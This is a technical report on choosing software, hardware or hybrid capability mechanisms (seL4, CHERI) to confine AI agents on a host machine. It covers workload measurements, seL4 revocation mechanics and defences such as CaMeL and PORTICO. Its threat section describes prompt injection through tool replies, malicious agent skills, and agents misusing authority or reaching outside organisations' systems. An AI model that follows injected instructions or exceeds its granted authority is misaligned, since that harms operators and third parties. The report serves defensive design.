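# Hardware, software or hybrid capabilities for an operating system that hosts AI agents

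## What capabilities are and where they are enforced

An operating system divides a computer's processor, memory and devices among the programs running on it and keeps those programs from interfering with one another. To prevent interference, it needs a rule for which resources each program may use. Linux and Windows mostly decide this by who started the program. A smaller family of systems decides it by which capabilities the program holds. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies one object, such as a file, a printer, a segment of memory or a message port, and records which operations its holder may perform on that object. *Capability- and Object-Based System Concepts* (Levy, 1984) likens it to a ticket or a key. A program can pass a capability on or make a weaker version of it, but it cannot edit the capability's bits, because otherwise it could grant itself access to anything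 on the machine.

The kernel, the processor or both must prevent programs from editing their capabilities. In seL4, a small kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, kernel code keeps the capabilities and checks them. In CHERI, a set of processor extensions from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, the processor does this. Anyone building a machine to host AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to decide which tools to call and what code to run, faces this choice. Agents, their tools and the code they write are added and removed while the machine runs, so their permissions must be too.

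### Permission by identity and permission by possession

Levy compares access control lists and capabilities using a table with a row for each user, a column for each object, and the permitted operations in the cells. A conventional system stores the table by column, so each file has an access control list of the users who may open it. A capability system stores it by row, so each user or program has a list of the objects it may use. Both hold the same information, but they differ in which objects a program can name. With access control lists, a program can name any object on the machine and ask for it, and the system then checks whether the program's user has permission. With capabilities, a program can name only the objects already in its list.

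Under the column approach, every program a user runs can reach everything that user can reach. Heiser (2020), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, gives the example of Alice, who wants a program she downloaded from the internet to process one file. Linux checks the file's permission settings against the user and group the program runs as, and the program runs as Alice, so it can open her other files too. Permission that applies to a program automatically, whether or not the task requires it, is called ambient authority. Heiser dismisses the usual remedies, such as containers, as hacks. That is a bit harsh, since containers do confine programs, but they do it by building a restricted environment around the program, which is a lot of machinery for handing over one file.

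With capabilities, Alice starts the program with a capability to read the input file and another to write the output file, and the program has no way to refer to anything else. She can also interpose a monitor. A capability is opaque to its holder, so one that appears to lead to a file may instead lead to the monitor, which inspects each request and performs only the acceptable ones. This lets an operator log or vet what an agent does without changing the agent.

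A Unix file descriptor, the number a program receives after opening a file, is fairly close to a capability because it refers to an entry in a table that only the kernel can alter. But the program usually obtained it by naming a path, and the kernel checked access to that path using the program's ambient authority. The Linux feature called "capabilities" is different from both. Heiser classes it as a form of access control list that applies to whole system calls.

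### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Ambient authority is most harmful when one program acts for another. The standard example comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* presents it as a "nearly true story".

Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler collected statistics about language features in a file there, (SYSX)STAT, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write files in SYSX. The company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in the same directory. Users running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one who had learned the name of the billing file supplied it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had its licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

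The compiler had some authority from the user and some from Tymshare, and it could not specify which to use when it opened a file. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds that none of them works. The compiler can't refuse all file names in other directories, since users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse everything in SYSX, because some users may legitimately write to that directory (and the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the code). Refusing only (SYSX)BILL leaves the other sensitive files exposed, including any added later. Tymshare eventually added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

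Here is the same job with capabilities:

1. Tymshare installs the compiler with a capability to write the statistics file, and no general licence over the directory.
2. The user runs the compiler and passes it a capability to the file that should receive the debugging output.
3. The compiler writes the debugging output through the user's capability and the statistics through its own.

The attack no longer works, because the user has no capability for the billing file and so cannot pass one to the compiler. Typing the file's name also fails, because the compiler no longer opens files by name on a user's behalf; the permission must come with the request.

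Heiser calls the problem unsolvable with access control lists. That seems slightly too strong, since Tymshare's extra system call would have protected the billing file. But access lists give a program no general way to specify whose authority it is using, and each patch covers only the cases its author thought of. With capabilities, the compiler can still write to both the debugging file and the statistics file, so a bug could send the debugging output to the statistics file and the kernel would allow it. Passing capabilities limits the damage a deputy can do to the things it was given access to, but doesn't ensure that it uses that access sensibly. Both problems also arise with agents. A tool server, a trusted component that performs an outside action such as sending mail on an agent's behalf, is in the compiler's original position if it accepts a file name from the agent and opens the file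 with its own permissions. And an agent that properly holds access to both a private document and an outgoing mail channel can mail out the document without failing any capability check.

### Kernel mode, address spaces and the trusted computing base

A processor runs code in at least two modes. Code in kernel mode has full control of the hardware, and the kernel is the part of the operating system that runs in this mode. Applications and agents run in user mode, without full control of the hardware. When a user-mode program needs something from the kernel, it makes a system call. The processor switches to kernel mode at a fixed entry point, and kernel code examines the request and returns either a result or a refusal.

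An address space is the set of virtual memory addresses a program can use. The memory management unit, a circuit in the processor, translates each address into a location in physical memory using tables that the kernel has written, and it raises a fault if the tables have no suitable entry. Two programs can both use address 5000 and reach different memory, and neither can reach the other's unless the kernel arranges it. Nearly all general-purpose computers keep programs apart this way. The protection is coarse because the unit translates memory in pages, commonly of 4,096 bytes, and applies the same tables to every part of a program. A library that parses images can therefore read encryption keys held elsewhere in the same address space.

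The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software whose failure could break a stated security property. Heiser puts the Linux kernel at about 20 million lines of source code, all of it running in kernel mode, where an exploitable bug can give an attacker control of the whole machine. He puts seL4 at about ten thousand lines. The comparison slightly overstates seL4's advantage because its kernel provides almost no services, so the system still needs file systems, network code and device drivers, which run as ordinary user-mode programs. Whether these programs belong in the trusted computing base depends on the security property. The file server belongs there, along with the kernel and the processor, if the property is that agent A cannot read agent B's files, but not if it is only that A cannot read B's memory. The trusted computing base can also include components that no designer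 meant to trust, as at Tymshare, where the safety of the billing records depended on the compiler.

### Two kinds of capability answer two questions

In seL4, a program makes a system call by invoking a capability. Each capability refers to an object the kernel manages, such as a thread, a block of physical memory, or an endpoint through which one program calls another. The program specifies the capability and an operation, and the kernel checks that the capability permits that operation on the object and aborts the call if it doesn't.

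CHERI works at a much smaller scale. *An Introduction to CHERI* (Watson, Moore and colleagues, 2019) describes a design in which the processor checks every load from memory, store and instruction fetch against a capability. The capability replaces the plain number that a program would otherwise use as a pointer, and adds limits on which addresses the program can reach through it and what it may do there.

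| | seL4 capability | CHERI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Names | a kernel object | a range of virtual addresses |
| Sits in | kernel memory | registers, and memory with a hidden tag bit |
| Checked by | kernel code | the processor |
| Checked at | each system call | each memory access |
| Stops, for example | an agent calling a mail server it has no capability for | a parser reading past the end of its buffer |

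The last row is the one that matters for a buyer. If a parser inside an agent overruns its buffer into other memory that the agent has mapped, no system call takes place, so seL4 has nothing to check. If an agent asks a server to send a message, the memory accesses involved may all be valid, and CHERI can't check whether the agent is allowed to send it. Because the two mechanisms check different things, a designer who picks one still needs some way to cover what the other checks.

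seL4 and CHERI overlap somewhat in what they govern. seL4 has capabilities for physical memory, so it also governs memory, but in whole pages. CHERI lets software seal a capability so that its holder can pass it around but not look inside, and software can use sealed capabilities to stand for its own objects. Both can also prevent a confused deputy, each at its own scale. Watson and colleagues give an example similar to the billing file, in which a program passes the kernel a pointer to a buffer in a system call. The kernel has access to far more memory than the buffer, and a bug could make it write past the end. If the pointer is a capability and the kernel works only through it, the processor blocks the overrun.

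Classical and CHERI capabilities also differ in whether they keep their meaning when they move between programs. Levy describes classical capabilities as independent of context, so a capability refers to the same object whichever program uses it. On a machine with a memory management unit, CHERI capabilities refer to virtual addresses, which have meaning only within their own address space. A capability copied unchanged from one process to another could therefore grant access to whatever the second process keeps at those addresses. Watson and colleagues warn that passing CHERI capabilities between Unix processes needs care. To give an agent access to something in another address space, an operating system needs more than the capability alone.

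### Where the two approaches came from

According to Levy's *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for a hypothetical operating system. A timesharing system at MIT then implemented capabilities in software and stored them in a region of memory that only the operating system could alter. A group at the University of Chicago began a hardware version in 1967 but never finished it.

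According to Levy's *The Plessey System 250*, the System 250, a British computer for controlling telephone exchanges, was the first working machine with capabilities in hardware and the first to be sold. A program loaded a capability into a special register holding a base address, a limit and a set of rights, and the processor checked each access against it. The machine had no kernel mode. The same mechanism also controlled access to files and other resources through "enter" capabilities, which let a program call the procedures managing a file without giving it access to the data behind them. Plessey wanted the system to run for fifty years between failures and to let engineers upgrade it while it was carrying calls.

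Cambridge's CAP computer, which Needham and Wilkes began in 1970 and which ran from 1976, was also a hardware design. Its microprogram and a 64-entry capability unit did the checking. Levy's *The Cambridge CAP Computer* shows how the design's generality complicated memory access. CAP let processes create and control subprocesses to any depth, so finding a word of memory meant following a chain of references. The capability unit existed largely to avoid repeating that search. In practice the system used only two levels of processes.

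Key Logic's *The Keykos Architecture* (1992) describes KeyKOS as "a capability-based system written in software". It ran on IBM's System/370 mainframes and later on two families of microprocessor. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, by Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, reports production use since 1983 and a kernel of about 20,000 lines of C. Hardy, Key Logic's senior architect, had feared that capabilities would use too much storage. He found that they replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms that the resulting systems were usually smaller than their access-list equivalents, though his position means this is not a neutral verdict. EROS, a later system, also implemented capabilities in software on commodity processors. *EROS*, by Shapiro, Smith and Farber (1999), tested the general belief that capability systems are slow and found the system's basic operations comparable in speed to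 similar ones in Linux. Those measurements covered single operations, so they are weaker evidence about the performance of a whole workload.

seL4 continues the software approach, though as a kernel it belongs to the L4 family of the 1990s. CHERI returns to hardware but keeps the kernel mode that Plessey and CAP did without, and the conventional memory management unit as well. The designers wanted existing C programs and Unix-style systems to carry on working. In exchange they gave up the single mechanism: on a CHERI machine running a Unix, the processor guards the pointers, and the files are still the kernel's business.

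### Three designs and four tests

The software design is a capability kernel, such as seL4, on an ordinary processor. The hardware design is a CHERI processor running a conventional kernel, such as CheriBSD, the Cambridge group's adaptation of the Unix-style system FreeBSD. The hybrid design uses both kinds of capability in one operating system. (The CHERI literature also uses "hybrid" in two other senses, for the architecture's coexistence with conventional memory management and for a way of compiling programs.) Hardy warned that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes lost more from the combined disadvantages than they gained from the combined advantages. This applies particularly to the hardware design, because CheriBSD is such a system. An agent on it can still be tricked into misusing its access to files, as the Tymshare compiler was, unless software above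 the processor prevents it.

Four criteria separate the designs:

- **Trusted computing base:** how much hardware and software has to work correctly for a given property to hold. A small kernel helps, but CHERI adds checking logic to the processor, and that logic counts too.
- **Performance:** what the checks cost on the workload in question. Software capabilities cost something whenever a program calls the kernel. Hardware capabilities are twice the size of ordinary pointers, so programs pay for them in memory even when they make no calls.
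- **Dynamic loading:** whether the system can take on a new agent, give it exactly the permissions it needs, and later remove it and withdraw them all. This is not a given. Heiser recommends building seL4 systems with a framework called the Microkit, which fixes the set of components and their connections before the machine starts.
- **Availability:** whether an operator can obtain the processor, kernel, drivers and compilers. seL4 runs on conventional Arm, x86 and RISC-V processors but has a limited stock of drivers and services. CHERI brings a Unix-style system with it and needs a processor with the extensions built in.

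## Describing the agents' workload, threats and permissions

An operator choosing among the three designs starts by describing how much memory the agents use, how often they call tools, what could go wrong, and what each agent is allowed to do to the outside world. Without this description, the operator can't estimate the total overhead of checks, which depends on how often they run, and may add protection against a threat the machine doesn't face.

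### How agents use a machine

An agent works in a loop. The model chooses a tool and its arguments, and a program called the framework runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then chooses again. In coding agents, the tool is usually a shell command. To the operating system, an agent therefore looks like a mostly idle process that keeps starting other programs, some of which use far more resources than it does.

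In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this second by second. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on software-engineering tasks 144 times, 111 with the model GLM-4.7-Flash on a local graphics processor and 33 with Claude Haiku 4.5 over the network. Each run had its own Linux container on a 24-core machine with 128 GB of memory. They presented the work at the AgenticOS workshop, which gave each submission at least two reviews but has no formal proceedings (AgenticOS workshop, *Agentic OS*, 2026).

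The framework used a steady 185 MB or so of memory. Test suites and package installations raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, and the largest peaks reached 2 to 4 GB. These bursts lasted a second or two. In the most extreme run, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB and averaged 264 MB. Processor use averaged 13% of one core with Haiku and 8% with GLM, so memory runs out first. If every agent reserves enough memory for its peak, a machine with 128 GB can hold 32 to 64 agents.

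The model accounted for 40–45% of the time from start to finish. The other 55–60% overstates the operating system's share for an agent already at work, because it includes starting the container and the agent. That took 31–48% of the total, mostly because the container software had to remap file ownership in images averaging 3.5 GB. Once the agent was running, tools took about 20% of the time with Haiku and 35% with GLM. Smaller images would shorten the start-up whether the machine uses hardware, software or hybrid capabilities.

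*AgentCgroup* doesn't report tool calls per second, but other logs allow a rough estimate. *Metal Sandbox* (2026) reports 16 coding sessions that averaged 45.1 minutes and issued 1,279 tool commands in total, or one command every 34 seconds per session. Excluding the time commands spent waiting to start, the interval was 18 seconds. Call durations vary widely. In *TraceLab* (2026) the mean was 16.8 seconds, but 70% of Claude's calls finished in under a second, and the 4.9% that ran for over a minute accounted for 92% of the tool time.

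Agents launch processes through their tool calls. *RECEIPT* (2026) covers 107 Claude Code sessions by a team of six developers over three months. The sessions contain 91,469 tool calls, about 855 per session. Of these calls, 58% were shell commands, each of which starts at least one process.

Agents also spend much of their time idle. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analyses a day of traffic from three deployed applications, including 35,037 coding sessions, and finds that sessions spent far more time idle than executing. Idle sessions still held their state, which has to be stored even though the agent is making no calls.

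Most of this evidence comes from coding agents, so operators whose agents do other work should measure their own workloads. *AgentLens* (2026) offers a reasonable template. It divides each run into planning, tool execution and waiting for the model, and shows the time lost to failed calls separately.

### A reference host for the arithmetic

The overhead estimates later in this report all use the numbers for the illustrative host below. A domain crossing is a call from one isolated component to another, such as an agent's request to a file server.

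| Quantity | Per agent or call | Whole host |
|---|---|---|
| Resident agents | – | 100 |
| Memory | 512 MB per agent | about 51 GB |
| Tool calls | 1 a second per agent | 100 a second |
| Domain crossings | 50 per tool call | 5,000 a second |
| Agents loaded | – | 10 a minute |
| Agents removed | – | 10 a minute |

The number of crossings per second is agents × calls per agent per second × crossings per call, or 100 × 1 × 50 = 5,000. Anyone with better figures can substitute them.

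The memory allowance covers the framework and a modest tool, but not peak use. If ten agents ran test suites at once and reached 2 GB each, the host would need about 15 GB more. The loading rate fits the measurements well. With 100 agents resident and ten leaving each minute, an agent stays ten minutes on average, and the runs in *AgentCgroup* had a median of 8.1 minutes. Sessions that sit idle between requests would stay longer, which would lower the loading rate.

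One call a second per agent is far too high for a sustained rate. At the pace of the *Metal Sandbox* sessions, 100 agents would together make about three calls a second and cause roughly 150 crossings a second. The higher rate is useful as a stress test, since a design that can handle 5,000 crossings a second can also handle 150. The figure of 50 crossings per call is an assumption, because the measurements above come from conventional systems, which don't divide a tool call among isolated servers in this way.

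The loading figure includes only agents. If 58% of calls are shell commands, as in *RECEIPT*, the host also starts at least 58 short-lived processes a second. Each process needs its own permissions, or it will run with all of the agent's permissions.

### Four threats

A memory bug in native code, such as a buffer overrun in a parser written in C, is the most familiar danger. An attacker who makes a file that triggers the bug may gain control of the program, even if the model behaves perfectly.

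Hostile generated code is meant to steal data or take over the machine. The agent may have written it, or it may have arrived in a package. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studies OpenClaw and three similar agents. OpenClaw is open source and can install third-party extensions, called skills, while it runs. Skills are mostly written instructions, but they can include programs. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026, and OpenClaw itself had more than 100 published vulnerabilities within months of its release.

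An agent can be misled even when its code is correct. In a prompt injection attack, the agent reads a web page or a tool's reply that contains an attacker's instructions, and it follows them. *AgentKernel* (2026) explains that the layers below the agent can't detect this attack because an instruction hidden in a tool's reply is well-formed data and breaks no rule about system calls.

An agent can misuse its authority without an attacker being involved. It holds permissions that its task justifies but uses them for something the operator didn't want, either through a misunderstanding or because it pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had reached the systems of outside organisations.

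The table shows what software capabilities, as in seL4, and hardware capabilities, as in CHERI, can do about each threat.

| Threat | Software capabilities | Hardware capabilities | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bug in native code | confine the damage to one address space and the services it may call | stop an access outside the buffer | a crash, or damage within the memory the code may use |
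| Hostile generated code | limit it to the objects it holds capabilities for | limit it to the memory it holds capabilities for, even in a shared address space | attacks on the kernel or processor, and leaks through timing |
| Misled agent | limit which services it can call | little direct help | anything its permissions allow |
| Misused authority | limit which services it can call | little direct help | anything its permissions allow |

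Lower layers cannot distinguish between the last two rows, because in both cases the agent makes valid requests with capabilities it holds. Software at higher layers can limit the effect of misleading instructions by marking data from untrusted sources and restricting what that data may influence. When an agent misuses its authority unprompted, there is no suspicious text to mark, so the operator can only grant less authority, grant it for a shorter time, or require a person's approval for irreversible actions.

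### Turning "mail this one person" into a capability

According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), the coding agents of 2026 ran with the developer's full privileges by default. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. An attacker who took over that code could presumably disable the check too, so the check has to run outside the agent.

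The kernel is outside the agent, but it manages threads, memory and message ports, and a task permission concerns recipients, documents and deadlines. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) makes this point about Linux and Windows: neither has any built-in notion that a process exists to serve a customer-support request. It still wants a lower layer that the agent can't bypass to mediate every consequential action. A tool server can connect the two levels. Suppose an agent may send mail to the company's accountant and to nobody else:

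1. The operator runs a mail server as a separate process and gives it the network capability and the account's password. The agent receives neither.
2. When the task begins, a trusted launcher has the mail server create a record of the permission: the accountant's address, one message, no attachments, valid until the task ends.
3. The launcher gives the agent a capability that refers to this record. The agent can use it but can't make it refer to another one.
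4. The agent invokes the capability with a subject and a text. The request has no field for a recipient.
5. The kernel confirms that the agent holds the capability and delivers the request. The mail server looks up the record, checks the limits, fills in the address and sends the message.
6. When the task ends, the mail server deletes the record, and the capability no longer does anything. (The kernel can also withdraw the capability itself, a mechanism that belongs with the removal of agents.)

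*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists what the record of a permission should include: the resource, the operation, any bounds on values, the expiry, whether the agent may pass the permission on, and any approval required. A permission passed to another agent should only become narrower.

Here, the kernel ensures that the agent has no other route to the network. The mail server alone enforces the rule about the recipient, so it belongs in the trusted computing base for that rule. It also must not accept an address from the agent, or it would have the same flaw as the Tymshare compiler.

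Even a correct server does not prevent the agent from putting any private document it has read into the text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) raises the same objection to sandboxes that permit outgoing mail, because an injected prompt can make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message.

### Limiting where data may go

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to close that gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as splitting the work between two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads untrusted material, such as web pages and incoming mail, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the plan, records each value's origin, and applies a policy before every tool call. If a malicious web page supplies a new recipient address,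 the interpreter can refuse to send to it because the address is recorded as coming from untrusted data.

CaMeL also has "capabilities", but these are restrictions attached to data inside the interpreter, and neither the kernel nor the processor checks them. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections while task performance stayed comparable. This is strong evidence that CaMeL protects against agents being misled, but weaker evidence that it prevents misuse of authority, because it trusts the user's request and the plan that the privileged model makes from it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the use of restricted Python for plans, because features such as dynamic typing and reflection make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow. A purpose-built language would be easier to analyse.

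*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) puts the checks in a Python runtime between the agents and the machine. An operation goes ahead only if the agent's process is live, the process holds a capability for the resource, the action is within the task's own limits, a fixed policy or a person approves it, and enough budget remains. A person's approval therefore can't make up for a missing capability. The runtime separately labels data with the highest sensitivity of any of its sources and sends it only to destinations cleared for that level, so permission to use a code repository doesn't include permission to upload a secret from it.

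The design suits a machine whose agents change while it runs. An agent may load a skill, write itself a new tool or start a child process, but none of these gives it more authority over existing resources. Zhang's treatment of Git, the version-control program, shows how much work it can take to define a narrow permission. Git has so many options, hooks and configuration settings that an agent free to choose the arguments can make it run other programs or contact other servers. Agent libOS therefore offers specific operations, such as inspecting changes or pushing to an already configured server, and never passes on arbitrary arguments.

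Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks through the full runtime and deliberately simple alternatives. In the full runtime, all 33 tasks passed the safety check and none of the 119 effects was unauthorised. With a plain wrapper around the tools, 39% of the tasks passed and 20 of the 29 effects were unauthorised. A wrapper that asked for confirmation had the same safety score. Removing individual parts of the runtime let through fewer unauthorised effects: 2 of 121 without separate namespaces for each process, 1 of 120 without the rule that narrows a child's permissions, and none of 118 without approval at each operation.

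These results show that the checks work on the cases their author anticipated. The main test used scripted plans, so it doesn't show how a real model would probe the boundary, and the alternatives were deliberately weak. In a smaller trial, a real model completed all 12 workflows safely, including some with injected instructions, but the trial used only one model configuration.

### Ending a permission with its subtask

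A narrow permission can still last too long. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a coding agent that must add a timeout setting to one source file and pass it on to a second. The agent needs the second file for a few minutes, but an ordinary allowlist lets it access that file for the whole run.

His system, PORTICO, places a monitor between the agent and its tools. Someone writes a contract before the run. In the example, the contract makes the first file and its tests available from the start, makes the second file available on request, and forbids access to the packaging notes. When the agent requests the second file, the monitor checks the request against the contract and issues a handle, an opaque token valid only for that file, those operations and that grant. When the tests pass, the monitor cancels the handle, and any later attempt to use it fails before reaching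 the file. The agent can't prolong or reopen a grant by describing its progress, because the monitor counts only events from trusted sources, such as a test it launched itself or a person's approval.

Santos-Grueiro built a comparison system to isolate the effect of cancellation. It issued the same grants as PORTICO at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both systems completed all ten test runs. When the agent later tried to reread the file, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts and the comparison system allowed them all. In six further cases with a live model, covering file writes, changes to Git data and network traffic, PORTICO blocked every late action and the comparison system blocked none.

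A system that cancels handles should reject cancelled handles, so these figures mainly confirm that the code works as intended. The completion rates are more informative. On tasks that often needed access beyond the initial permissions, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed allowlist. Without a way to request more than the initial permissions, the success rate fell to 21%. In a supplementary set of 42 runs, PORTICO finished 31 and the version without cancellation finished all 42. The difference was partly due to contracts that closed a grant too early or offered no way to reopen it.

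An operator who wants permissions this tight must allow time to write good contracts, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how much. Recording one successful run and permitting whatever it used probably won't work, because when Zheng and colleagues ran the same task three times, the agent produced three different solutions and changed different files.

The test system handled one request at a time. If calls overlap, the monitor has to check the handle again immediately before the action. Otherwise, a call it has approved can take effect after the grant has closed.

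### What each design needs from the host

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares its name with the workshop, is the only one of the four designs that extends to the kernel. Each agent declares its inputs, outputs, network destinations and tools in a manifest before it starts, and a build tool then gives it an interface with only those actions. For example, only an agent that declares mail receives a SendMessage operation. Agents get no general file, socket or process operations, and a gateway outside the agent holds the passwords and handles the network protocols. The design applies the approach of the earlier mail server example to everything the agent does.

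Zhao and colleagues take seL4 as a model for the small kernel underneath and list CHERI among the ways to confine the agent's code. Their design is conceptual, and they report no experiments. They acknowledge that existing software wouldn't run unmodified inside it, that each request may need several switches between components, and that the layer interpreting requests would be more complex than the kernel. They also warn that individually permitted actions can be harmful in combination, as when an agent fetches internal data, summarises it and emails the summary. Like Zhang, they propose labels that follow the data, with human approval for the riskiest paths.

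| Design | What enforces the permission | Evidence | What it assumes of the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | an interpreter that runs the plan | nearly all AgentDojo injections stopped | an intact interpreter, and no route to the tools around it |
| Agent libOS | a Python runtime, at each operation | 0 of 119 effects unauthorised in scripted tasks | a trusted operating system, Python interpreter and storage |
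| PORTICO | a monitor between agent and tools | 10 of 10 late reuses refused | a sound kernel and sandbox, and no tool calls outside the monitor |
| AgenticOS | a small kernel, a policy layer and a gateway | none | working hardware isolation, a correct kernel and trustworthy manifests |

CaMeL's entry in the last column is inferred from how it works; the other three come from the systems' papers. Zhang says that Agent libOS does not replace a kernel-grade sandbox. Some of the tool programs it launches run as native code with the host user's privileges. An attacker who exploits a memory bug in one of these programs can open files and network connections without going through the runtime, so its permission checks never run.

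The host therefore has to prevent the agent from tampering with the enforcing program and ensure that the agent can reach files, devices and the network only through that program. A capability kernel does both fairly directly, because a process starts with only the capabilities its creator gives it. A carefully configured Linux container can also do both, but its trusted computing base includes a far larger kernel. Hardware capabilities matter most where the enforcing program shares an address space with native tool code, because a stray write there could change a data label or restore a revoked permission.

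## How a kernel enforces capabilities in software

seL4 keeps every capability in kernel memory and gives programs only numbers with which to refer to them. A program can put any number it likes in a system call, but the call succeeds only if the kernel finds a suitable capability at that position in the program's own table.

### Objects, slots and the capability space

Heiser lists ten types of kernel object, but a program that launches agents mostly handles six. A thread control block represents a running thread. Frames are pieces of physical memory, and an address space determines which frames a thread can reach and at what addresses. An endpoint lets one thread call another. A CNode is a table of slots, each of which is empty or holds one capability. Untyped memory is free memory that a program can turn into any of the other types.

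The capabilities available to a thread make up its capability space. The thread control block records the root CNode of this space, which can also include further CNodes whose capabilities sit in the root's slots. *seL4 Reference Manual* (Grosvenor and Walker, 2026) describes how the kernel finds a slot. The program supplies an integer address. The kernel compares the address's leading bits with a fixed pattern, the guard, and the lookup fails if they differ. If they match, the kernel uses the next bits as an index into the CNode's slots. If the selected slot holds a capability to another CNode and the address has bits left, the kernel repeats the process in that CNode with the remaining bits.

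A simple agent needs only one CNode. With 16 slots, the index takes 4 bits, and on a 64-bit machine a guard of 60 zeros fills the rest of the address. Addresses 0 to 15 lead to the 16 slots, and every other address fails the guard check. Each slot takes 32 bytes, so the agent's whole capability space occupies 512 bytes. The capabilities in it cover everything the agent can ask of the kernel, except giving up the rest of its time slice, which needs no capability.

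### Turning free memory into objects

At boot, seL4 sets aside memory for its own code and data and starts one program, the root task. It gives the root task capabilities to all remaining memory, called untyped memory. After that, a program must supply the memory for any object it asks the kernel to create. Heiser (2026) points out in *seL4* that this prevents one program from using up kernel memory that another needs.

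On the reference host, a launcher could set aside a 512 MB untyped region for each agent and create the agent's thread, tables and frames from it. Each frame's capability needs a slot. With 4 KB pages, 512 MB holds 131,072 frames, so the slots take about 4 MB per agent. With 2 MB pages, they take 8 KB.

Six operations do most of the work:

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Retype | turns untyped memory into objects and puts a capability with full rights to each one in a slot |
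| Copy | puts another capability to the same object in an empty slot |
| Mint | copies a capability and can remove rights or attach a badge, a number that identifies the copy |
| Move | transfers a capability to another slot and empties the old one |
| Delete | empties one slot |
| Revoke | deletes every capability derived from the chosen one, but keeps the chosen one |

Minting never adds rights, because the kernel silently reduces any request for more rights than the source capability has. All the operations except retyping act on CNodes, so a program needs a capability to a CNode before it can rearrange even its own slots. An agent without one can use its capabilities but can't copy them.

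### How the kernel finds every descendant

Whenever a program retypes memory or copies or mints a capability, the kernel records where the new capability came from. This record, the capability derivation tree, is complete because only kernel code can create capabilities. The kernel stores the tree in the capability slots, keeping links beside each capability to its neighbours in the tree. To revoke a capability, the kernel follows these links and deletes every descendant, and the programs holding them don't have to cooperate and can't hide copies. CHERI has no such tree, and Agrawal notes in *Experience of running hybrid CHERI userspace on seL4* that finding every copy of a hardware capability means scanning memory instead.

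Here is the part of the tree that concerns the mail server's endpoint, with each capability's holder in brackets:

```
mail endpoint, no badge             (launcher)
├── no badge, receive only          (mail server)
├── badge 17                        (launcher)
│   ├── badge 17                    (agent A)
│   └── badge 17                    (agent A's helper)
└── badge 18                        (launcher)
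    └── badge 18                    (agent B)
```

If the launcher revokes its own badge 17 capability, agent A and its helper lose access to mail, but agent B keeps it. Revoking the capability at the top would disconnect all three and the mail server.

It is convenient for the launcher to keep its own badge 17 capability, because one revocation then removes both agent A's copy and the helper's. If the launcher minted the capability directly into agent A's slot, the helper's copy would be a child of agent A's. The launcher holds a capability to agent A's CNode, so it could still remove both, but it would have to revoke through agent A's slot first, which removes the helper's copy, and then delete agent A's capability. Deleting agent A's capability first would leave the helper's copy in place.

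The tree also has a depth limit. An ordinary original capability can have one level of children, and a copy of a child becomes that child's sibling. Endpoints get one more level because a newly badged capability counts as an original. As a user noted in *Support for multiple levels of derived capabilities?* on seL4's mailing list, if A passes a capability to B and B passes it to C, B can't revoke C's copy. The message concerned an early version, but the 2026 manual describes the same limit. In the tree above, agent A therefore can't use revocation to withdraw its helper's access to mail, and when the launcher revokes its own badge 17 capability, both lose access. To control helpers individually, an operator can have the launcher mint a badge for each.

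Revoking an untyped capability destroys every object made from that memory, and the launcher can then reuse the region. The old contents may remain until the next retype, when the kernel clears them. Revocation can stop halfway if it destroys the thread that requested it or the slot holding the untyped capability. A launcher should therefore keep its own thread and slots outside the memory it gives to agents.

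### One call, from the agent to the tool server and back

An endpoint capability can carry four rights. Read lets its holder receive messages, Write allows sending them, and Grant allows attaching capabilities to a message. GrantReply is a weaker form of Grant that only lets a caller receive an answer. An agent needs Write and GrantReply to call a tool server.

Suppose that agent A holds the badge 17 capability in slot 2 and that the mail server is waiting for requests.

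1. The agent's code puts a subject and a text in its message registers. The first few are processor registers, and the rest are in a small buffer in memory.
2. The code makes the system call seL4_Call with address 2, and the processor switches to kernel mode.
3. The kernel looks up slot 2. If the slot is empty or its capability lacks the Write right, the kernel returns an error and the mail server receives nothing.
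4. The kernel finds that the capability refers to an endpoint where the mail server is waiting, and it copies the message and the badge to the server. If the server were busy, the agent would wait in a queue.
5. The kernel checks for GrantReply or Grant and gives the server a reply capability, which refers directly to the agent's waiting thread. Without either right, the message would still arrive, but the agent's thread would stay suspended.
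6. The mail server looks up the record for badge 17, checks the request against it, and sends the mail through the network server, which it calls in the same way.
7. The server invokes the reply capability with the result. The kernel copies the result to the agent, wakes the agent's thread and invalidates the reply capability.

If the launcher destroys the agent during step 6, the kernel destroys the reply capability, but the mail may already have gone out.

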